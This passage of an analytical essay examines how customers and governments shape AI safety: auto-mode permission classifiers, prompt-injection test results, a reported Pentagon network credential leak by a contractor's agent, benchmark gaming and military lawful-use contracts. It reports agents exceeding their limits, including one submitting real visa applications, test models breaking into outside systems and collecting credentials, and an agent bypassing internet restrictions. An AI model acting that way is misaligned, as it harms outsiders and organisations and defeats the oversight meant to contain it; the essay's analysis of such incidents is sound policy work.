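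Users may also give the agent more to do once it stops interrupting them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions over a few months and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A user as inattentive as the average tester would let through eight or nine of the ten dangerous actions, while auto mode, at the 17% miss rate, would let through one or two. But if the user then gave the agent about five times as much to do, auto mode would let through as many dangerous actions as the user had before. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which is far less than a fivefold increase, although the number of finished changes may understate how much agents do unattended.

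Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Automated review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with Full Access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which may do better.

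In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It left the mode optional for larger organisations at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. In October, it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic also stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the extra tokens the classifier uses, which removes one reason to switch it off. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asked whether Auto-review counted against paid usage and how to disable it. A single complaint doesn't show how many customers share this concern.

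### Who gets the protection

Some businesses wanted auto mode because it was safer, as one would expect when a safeguard mostly protects the buyer. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted it because constant permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

Anthropic's evidence is mostly about harm to users and their companies. In one analysis, it used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The analysis counted only serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, which occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The top of the severity scale was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The prompt-injection test counted attacks that could hurt the user. Neither result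 shows how well auto mode protects people outside the company.

| Arrangement | Protection for the user | Protection for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on | Good if the user reads them | Only if the user notices the risk and cares about it |
| Prompts off | Only the model's own caution | Only the model's own caution |
| Isolated environment | Strong for everything outside it | Strong while the agent has no network access |
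| Automatic reviewer | Blocks most harmful actions the user didn't ask for | Covers leaks and shared systems, but depends on what the user authorises |

Isolation is the only one of these arrangements that can protect strangers from a careless user, but it is hardest to use when the agent has to deal with strangers. A personal agent that answers someone's email needs access to the inbox, which includes messages from people who had no say in granting that access. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* describes personal agents as turning into software with permanent access to email and work tools.

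An agent can also involve outsiders without anyone intending it. TecnoAndroid relays an incident from Anthropic's internal tests in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy didn't work, so the model went to the real website. The State Department received twenty incomplete visa applications between May and August and processed none of them.

### A contractor's agent on a Pentagon network

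On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported a more serious case, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*. According to WIRED's unnamed sources, a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. The system runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, and holds sensitive data that officials must review before release.

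The contractor reportedly gave the agent their login details to write code and set up cloud servers, which gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent ran for two months and, while using the internet for its work, appears to have sent the login details, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged that site as high risk because a flaw could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials.

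Accenture said that a thorough, independent investigation had found no merit in the allegations and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not identify the investigators or, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, clarify whether it was denying that the connection and data transfer had happened. The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, and The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* reports that WIRED found no indication of hackers reaching a classified system.

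If the sources are right, the contractor saved some time on routine work, while the agencies and anyone who depended on them bore most of the risk. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, told WIRED that code could behave normally on the unclassified NIPRNet and then do something malicious on a classified network.

It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the contractor had switched off permission prompts. Prompts might not have helped, since someone willing to hand over an administrator's password would probably have approved the commands that followed. Auto mode's rules against sending secrets to outside sites might have stopped the transfer, but the employee, rather than the employer, chooses the settings on a personal account. Anthropic referred WIRED to its usage policy, which forbids users to bypass security controls without authorisation.

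The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, advises organisations not to use agents in national security or critical infrastructure. It also recommends against any agent that reads untrusted material and can run arbitrary code, which would rule out much of what programmers now use agents for. Few buyers are likely to give up that much. A narrower rule would give agents their own limited credentials and never a person's full access. It would have prevented most of what WIRED's sources describe, but somebody has to enforce it. Matt Triner, who founded an IT consultancy in Washington, told WIRED that contractors can be afraid of losing contracts if they disclose a breach. The Pentagon may therefore be slow to learn that a supplier has given an agent too much access.

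## Benchmark rankings and the pressure to release quickly

Customers can also influence how long a provider tests a model before selling it. Providers publish a new model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems, and several websites rank models by these scores. A provider that spends another month testing a model may lose sales to a rival if buyers follow the rankings, can switch easily and would leave over a short delay. There is good evidence that no model keeps the top rank for long, but much less evidence that a delay drives customers away.

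### How businesses use rankings

In 2025 a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that companies used public benchmarks as a first filter, then relied on tests with their own data and on their developers' opinions.

When customers use benchmark rankings to choose which models to try, the rankings matter most for models near the cut-off. Suppose a bank has time to try three models out of ten. The fourth-ranked model gets no trial, even if it scored half a point below the third and would have handled the bank's documents better. Its provider has a strong reason to release an improved version soon. The bank can't tell from its own trial whether the provider spent two weeks or two months checking that version for dangerous abilities.

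Developers' use of models follows the rankings only loosely. Vercel runs a platform that developers use to send requests to many different models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of the platform's text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. The best open models trail the closed ones by about four months. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Developers seem to use cheaper models for much of their work and pay extra for a stronger one when they need it. For the work they give to cheaper models, it would matter little if the best model came out a few weeks late.

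### Why the top model may not be the best

Providers can tune a model to a particular test. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, to Chatbot Arena, where it reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Arena voters mark down refusals, so a provider can sometimes climb the ranking by making its model refuse less often.

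A provider can also test many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Arena before launching Llama 4. Suppose a provider submits ten equally good versions, and random error typically moves a score by 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 8 points too high, which gives the provider an advantage over a rival that submits only one version.

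Other errors come from the tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had programmers check 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, and they flagged 61% because the automatic marking might reject a correct solution. Faults like these matter more as scores rise. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A score of 99% probably means that the key was in the model's training data.

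Combining many benchmarks makes a ranking harder to manipulate. The research institute Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. But the mix of tests changes, which can change a model's rank. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index.

### How often businesses switch

Most businesses adopt new models without changing provider. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that 11% of the teams it surveyed had switched providers in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Customers who stay with their provider will usually wait some weeks for its next model.

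Switching models may also be getting harder. Some executives in a16z's survey said agents had made it harder, because a company that has spent months adjusting its instructions and checks to one model has to redo that work for another. Simple requests are still easy to move between models.

Anthropic's accounts show rapid growth but little about how often customers switch providers. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. That could mean new models attract customers from rivals, or existing customers move from an old Claude model to a new one. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much by September, counting those who had left. With growth that fast, the total could look healthy even if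 a tenth of them had left.

Providers may still worry about customers who haven't left. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract. The company can't tell in advance which of them would put up with a delay.

### What a week of testing costs

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A provider expecting a seven-week lead would lose more than a quarter of it by testing for two more weeks.

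However, these leads are probably worth less than GPT-4's was. The Decoder notes that each new leader now improves on the last by a smaller amount, so a customer gives up less by staying with the second-place model. The count also covers models rather than companies, so a provider can lose the lead to its own next model.

Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. Customers would keep paying for the older models if a new one were delayed, so a week's delay would cost Anthropic far less than that. If the new model raised sales by 5%, each week of delay would cost about $65 million.

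Suppose an extra week of testing would lower the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points, and the accident would cost the provider $1 billion and other people $4 billion. The week would save the provider $20 million on average, which is less than the $65 million it would earn by releasing the model without waiting, so it would release. But the average saving would be $100 million if other people's losses were included. The provider would choose to wait only if its own share of the damage exceeded $3.25 billion.

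The real cost of a delay could be higher if customers who leave during it never come back, or lower if the provider can run most of its tests while still training the model. Some buyers want speed for its own sake, including the Pentagon, which wants new models within thirty days of their public release.

### Evidence that providers tested less

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this "reckless". The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests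 had become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing risks.

Eight sources make it credible that testing time was shortened, but all these accounts come from one newspaper report. Less time doesn't always mean worse testing, since a company can automate tests that people used to run by hand. The coverage attributes the change to competition with other providers, but doesn't show that any customer had threatened to leave.

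A provider can also speed up a release by testing for fewer dangers. That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI can still act against people who use its models for propaganda, but only after they start.

Anthropic also dropped a commitment. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections because the model might help novices build bioweapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had not fully defined ASL-4 by then. It had described which capabilities would require ASL-4, but not the detailed tests it had promised for early warning signs.

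Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It applied the stricter protections to Opus 4, so the episode is better evidence of a weakened promise than of a rushed release.

Testing time may shrink further for reasons unrelated to customers. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that, with AI systems helping to build their successors, new models could develop so quickly that it might not have time to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

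### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it plans to use as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The appendix was still in the July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

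Suppose Anthropic discovers that it can't yet protect a new model against misuse. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can delay the release for six months and still be ahead. But if the rival is three weeks behind and has weaker safeguards, customers who want the most capable model would soon switch to the rival's less protected one. The delay might then not prevent any harm, and it could even make things worse by taking money and influence away from the more careful company.

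Every provider can make this argument. If each of three companies keeps going because the other two might, none pauses, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. The condition will also rarely hold if a typical lead lasts seven weeks. Anthropic could have a longer lead in models it hasn't released, but outsiders would struggle to check.

The policy refers to competitors, not customers, but competitors matter partly because customers can switch to them. If they couldn't, a rival's release during a pause would cost Anthropic little revenue.

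### Whether OpenAI's pauses cost it customers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be a contained cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training for models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. GPT-6 Astra went on sale to its first customers on 3 September.

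OpenAI paused more training that month after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, Dagens PS reports in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

OpenAI's revenue rose anyway. In August, press reports put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at just over $40 billion. By October, OpenAI had told investors that the figure had reached $50 billion, that growth had sped up since the launch of Astra, and that it expected $70 billion by the end of the year. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes these numbers to a Reuters source, and OpenAI declined to comment. Axios reported nearly $70 billion in September, but its sources may have been quoting the forecast, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead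 of Its IPO* (2026) also gives about $50 billion for October.

The pauses did not cause an obvious collapse in sales. But customers in October were buying Astra, which was only a few weeks old, and nobody knows how much more they would have spent if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had also cut the prices of its cheaper models, and it said the cuts increased usage. A delay could have cost it billions of dollars in extra sales even while its total revenue kept growing.

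### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during tests because a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. One early model gained administrator access, collected login details and read a person's private information, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises. Separately, it delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft.

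The company's revenue growth fell from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but the dollar increase fell less sharply, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The training delay probably explains little of the slowdown, because a model at such an early stage would not have reached customers until months later.

The slowdown has several other possible causes. Anthropic told investors that 5–7% of its revenue had come from distillation, in which developers train their own models on Claude's answers, and that it had cut this back sharply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. If distillation had made up 6% of second-quarter revenue and then stopped completely, the rest of the business would have grown by 56% instead of 47%. Enforcing the rules against distillation would have cost Anthropic significant revenue,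 but it would explain less than a tenth of the slowdown.

Business Standard also reports that Meta and Microsoft, both significant Anthropic customers, were using more of their own AI tools. However, The Indian Express found that each of Anthropic's five largest customers spent a record amount that quarter. Anthropic doesn't name the five, but if Meta and Microsoft are among them, they were still spending more with Anthropic than before.

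Prices also fell. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, and OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July, according to Yeni Şafak. The dispute over data retention, the poor reception of some Opus models and government action may also have contributed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a post on a personal blog, describes a federal order of 12 June that suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models. If the suspension lasted into July, it would have reduced third-quarter sales.

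Figures from October are better evidence that customers reward new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. By the end of October its annualised revenue was $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the annualised rate had risen by only about $3 billion, to $71 billion, between the middle of the quarter and its end. Growth seems to have picked up after the launch, although Anthropic may calculate its annualised figure differently from the revenue in its accounts.

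Even if Opus 5.5 caused the whole increase, this would show the value of a better model, not how much a provider loses by releasing it a few weeks later. A platform such as Vercel could test that better by tracking the same developers' daily spending when a provider postpones a finished model, and checking whether those who moved to a rival came back after the launch.

### Pressure from investors and research rivals

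Besides customer demand, spending commitments are a reason to release quickly. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express. It owes much of this money even if customers use Claude less than it expects. A small drop in demand is therefore more dangerous for Anthropic than for a company that can cut costs when sales fall.

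Investors also respond to slower growth. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month. Shareholders can't easily force the company to release a model, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Although Anthropic had disclosed safety delays, it raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day.

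AI providers would still compete over research even if customers were content with existing models. In thezvi, Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A provider trying to build it has a reason to train its next model quickly, even if it never sells that model.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace of improvement. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said the call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, not the ones it was selling. Dagens PS also cites Reuters as reporting that Opus 5.5 was meant as a response to the success of OpenAI's Astra. Competition for customers evidently affected Anthropic's release plans, though none of this shows that the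 company cut its testing short.

Anthropic has also proposed a global agreement on how to slow development, with a way to verify that competitors comply, according to To Vima. If every provider delayed its next model by the same two months, customers couldn't get a newer one by switching, and a careful provider would lose fewer sales by testing for longer. Open models would limit how long such a delay could last, because they are only about four months behind and some of their developers might not sign.

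## The terms that defence and intelligence buyers ask for

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract and accepted the company's usage restrictions, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. A month earlier, OpenAI had won a one-year contract worth up to $200 million for work such as data analysis and cybersecurity, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop buying AI with such restrictions.

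The money alone doesn't give the Pentagon much power over these companies, since $200 million is about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in October 2026. But the US government can also tell its other suppliers not to use a provider's models.

### The January 2026 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the new terms in a strategy memo on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). The memo gave the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models free of usage-policy constraints that could limit lawful military applications. This is a conditional purchase that applies to every supplier at once, so each provider knew that its rivals faced the same demand and that one of them might accept.

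Hegseth wanted the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A top-ranked model typically holds its lead for seven weeks, so one that arrived on the thirtieth day would have less than three weeks left at the top. The deadline doesn't directly push providers to release models sooner, because the 30 days start at public release. A provider could spend two extra months testing a model before release and still qualify. After release, though, the provider has only 30 days to install the model on secure networks and adapt its filters to military work, and the Pentagon has to fit any testing of its own into the same period.

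Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He didn't estimate either risk, and the balance surely depends on the task. If a model misfiles a request for spare parts, someone can correct it the next day. But the memo also covers agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, where a mistake may kill people before anyone notices.

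The new rules will make it harder for officials to go more slowly. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes testing and certification. Future funding for AI projects depends mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. A model that often refuses requests will probably be used less, much as refusals do badly with Arena voters. Hegseth also told programme managers to build systems whose parts the Pentagon can replace quickly, which would make it easier to drop a strict provider.

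### What a lawful-use clause changes

A lawful-use clause takes away the provider's right to object to a legal use under its usage policy, but it doesn't make any illegal use legal.

In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that US authorities can legally buy people's information from data brokers. He argues that if they buy enough and use AI to analyse it, the result may amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

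Suppose an agency buys a month of location records for 10 million phones. If an analyst needs half an hour to work out where one phone's owner lives, works and worships, the whole set would take 5 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,500 analysts. Few agencies would take that on, but an agency with a capable model might finish in days.

A provider whose usage policy bans mass domestic surveillance could object to this project and suspend the account. If it had signed a lawful-use clause with no exceptions, it would have no contractual grounds to do either. The model might still refuse if the provider had trained it to, but the agency could then complain that it wasn't getting what it had paid for.

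The clause also affects who decides doubtful cases. The government's own lawyers will usually judge first whether a use is legal, and on a classified network they may be the only ones who do. People whose records an agency analysed in secret are unlikely to find out, so they can't easily challenge the analysis in court.

For weapons, the clause means that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard for any use of force, not a higher standard of meaningful human control, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth did not rescind the Pentagon's long-standing preference for human control, but Defense One expects that commanders may interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

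### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, also covers the intelligence agencies. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval.

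A unit shouldn't lose its planning software mid-operation because a provider's monitoring has flagged the account. But several safeguards depend on the provider being able to interrupt a customer's service. If a provider discovered that planted instructions could hijack its model, it would want to tighten a filter or withdraw the model at once. Either step might count as degrading the system. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* suggests that companies could take such steps with prior approval, so the provider would have to persuade the military first.

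Trump did ask for some kinds of safety. The systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. Controllable here means that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A military would mostly want these protections for its own sake, since a weapon that malfunctions endangers the soldiers using it. They can also protect civilians, for example by preventing a malfunction that would lead to an attack on the wrong building.

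The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban wouldn't stop the project with 10 million phones if buying and analysing the records is lawful. The memorandum creates no legal rights, so nobody can sue to enforce it, and anyone wronged by an agency would have to rely on the Constitution or another law. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

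The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes this to mean companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The requirement also covers subcontracts, so a provider could lose military business that it gets through a cloud company. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year if national security requires them.

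### What OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful purposes" terms without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon later labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

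OpenAI's published contract language was narrower. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and, consistent with existing surveillance law, prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An agency could have argued that records anyone can buy aren't private, or that its monitoring had some constraints. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the wording left legitimate questions about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

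On 2 March OpenAI published revised terms, which say the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers deliberate tracking with purchased data, so OpenAI's terms now forbid the project with 10 million phones even if it is lawful. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

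The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for surveillance of Americans. An agency that bought records to find a foreign spy might also collect the records of thousands of Americans and call that incidental. The final contract's terms are also uncertain. Sources told Axios that nobody had formally signed the revision by the next morning, SiliconANGLE reported, and Rosen notes that the public hasn't seen the full contract.

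The limit on weapons depends more on government policy. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control in some situation, this sentence would no longer stop the models from directing weapons there. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes won't loosen it. In the published text, the testing rules refer to the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the sentence on human control doesn't specify a date. OpenAI may have firmer language that it hasn't published.

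OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the models in the cloud, updates its own classifiers and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. This argument is convincing for a drone that loses its radio link, but less so for one that stays connected. Keeping the models in the cloud also doesn't prevent them from suggesting targets for a person to approve. AI already contributes to target selection in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, according to Rosen.

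Misuse is harder for the classifiers to detect here than with ordinary customers. A logistics officer and someone tracking protesters could send the same request to match two tables of coordinates. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask what the tables are for, but they can't ask about every request. OpenAI says it could end the contract if they found a breach. It isn't clear how that right, or its freedom to update the classifiers, fits with the June memorandum.

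OpenAI claims other AI companies had reduced or removed their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It doesn't name the companies or give evidence. If the claim is true, those customers were already exempt from some safeguards before Hegseth's memo, and a lawful-use clause would remove most of the remaining restrictions.

### The agreements of May 2026

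In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*, describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and gives no contract terms. Oracle (2026) also said its agreement was for "lawful use".

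OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it received. These announcements don't show whether the others got the ban on domestic surveillance, or even wanted it. Google may have negotiated stricter terms than OpenAI's or accepted the standard clause with no exceptions. The difference matters because an agency with eight suppliers can send a sensitive job to whichever has the loosest terms.

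Most military users probably never come near these limits. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in its first five months, and much of their use was presumably office work. A supplier could therefore keep a few prohibitions and still sell the military AI for nearly all its everyday work.

### Limits that remain in law

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy. It requires testing, review and "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The Pentagon can rewrite these requirements because no statute sets them. Trump's memorandum ordered it to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would reduce the risks if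 a revision compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026).

MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has already changed its AI policy so that its chief AI officer can allow even prohibited uses, as long as the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy. If a use was forbidden only by department policy, a lawful-use clause does not prevent it once the officer waives the prohibition.

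| Use | US law and policy | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking Americans with purchased data | Mostly lawful, according to Jain | Forbidden if deliberate |
| Mass surveillance of foreigners | Needs a foreign intelligence purpose | No further ban |
| Weapons that attack without human control | Testing, review and "appropriate" human judgment | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control; cloud only |
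| Suggesting targets for a person to approve | Law of armed conflict | No specific ban |

Congress may put firmer limits into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the military to keep records of how those weapons select targets. The draft would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But it encourages the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous weapons, and its protections for Americans against surveillance are less specific than those in some rival bills. The Pentagon has also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would check the testing.

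The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, the Arms Control Association reports. The House passed it in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its own bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills will expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

### Civilian agencies and allied countries

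The government tried to put similar terms into civilian contracts and then withdrew them. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys software for federal agencies, proposed an irrevocable licence to use AI for any lawful purpose. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) quotes a further rule that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. This went beyond a lawful-use clause, because a provider could keep its usage policy out of the contract and still break the rule if its model declined a request.

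Suppliers objected, and the June revision dropped both provisions (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The revised licence covered only the purposes in each contract. Suppliers had also objected to other terms, including a ban on foreign components, so it's hard to tell how much the refusal rule mattered to them. Still, the episode suggests that providers can resist a government's terms when they object together. The final clause took effect on 19 October and overrides suppliers' commercial agreements (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). Some conflicts with usage policies may therefore remain.

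The Pentagon has begun to ask for more information about safeguards. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that suppliers may have to hand over their usage policies and content moderation details under guidance on ideological neutrality from October 2026. Officials could use this information to judge whether a model's safeguards are effective, which buyers usually struggle to do, and also to find refusals to complain about.

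Allied governments often have less influence over American providers. Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, an American software company, so a decision in Washington to cut off Anthropic could also disrupt British systems. Rosen also reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentators see an advantage in China's policy of military-civil fusion, which ties civilian technology companies to the armed forces. That policy presumably leaves Chinese providers less room to refuse military demands.

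### Who should set the limits

The administration argues that people whom voters can hold responsible should make military decisions. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected the executives of OpenAI or Google. If each of eight suppliers wrote its own rules, what a soldier could do might depend on which model was running.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, also says in Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic* that he needs "a reliable, steady partner" who is "not going to wig out in the middle". A supplier that withdrew during a battle could get people killed, and a government is right to guard against that. But a contract could forbid sudden withdrawal and still exclude certain uses. If a provider states its limits before signing, they won't come as a surprise, and the government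 can buy from someone else.

Michael could reply that nobody can list in advance what a military will need. His talks with Anthropic covered hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, and a prohibition that sounds sensible in peacetime might rule out the only defence against them. It would be too late to renegotiate during an attack. This is a good reason to write narrow prohibitions with emergency exceptions, but a weaker reason to have no prohibitions, particularly on domestic surveillance, where an agency usually has time to ask.

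The argument from democracy also depends on legislators having decided what the law should allow. Congress left data brokers' records largely open to government buyers without deciding whether a model could use them to follow 10 million people. Until legislators consider that question, "lawful" includes many uses that voters have never had a chance to reject. The executive branch also writes some of the rules, so it can widen what a lawful-use clause permits without going to Congress.

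A supplier that declines to take part isn't overruling the government, any more than an engineer who won't work on weapons is. If every company able to build a frontier model refused the same use, together they would have a veto. The military is far from facing one, since eight companies have signed agreements.

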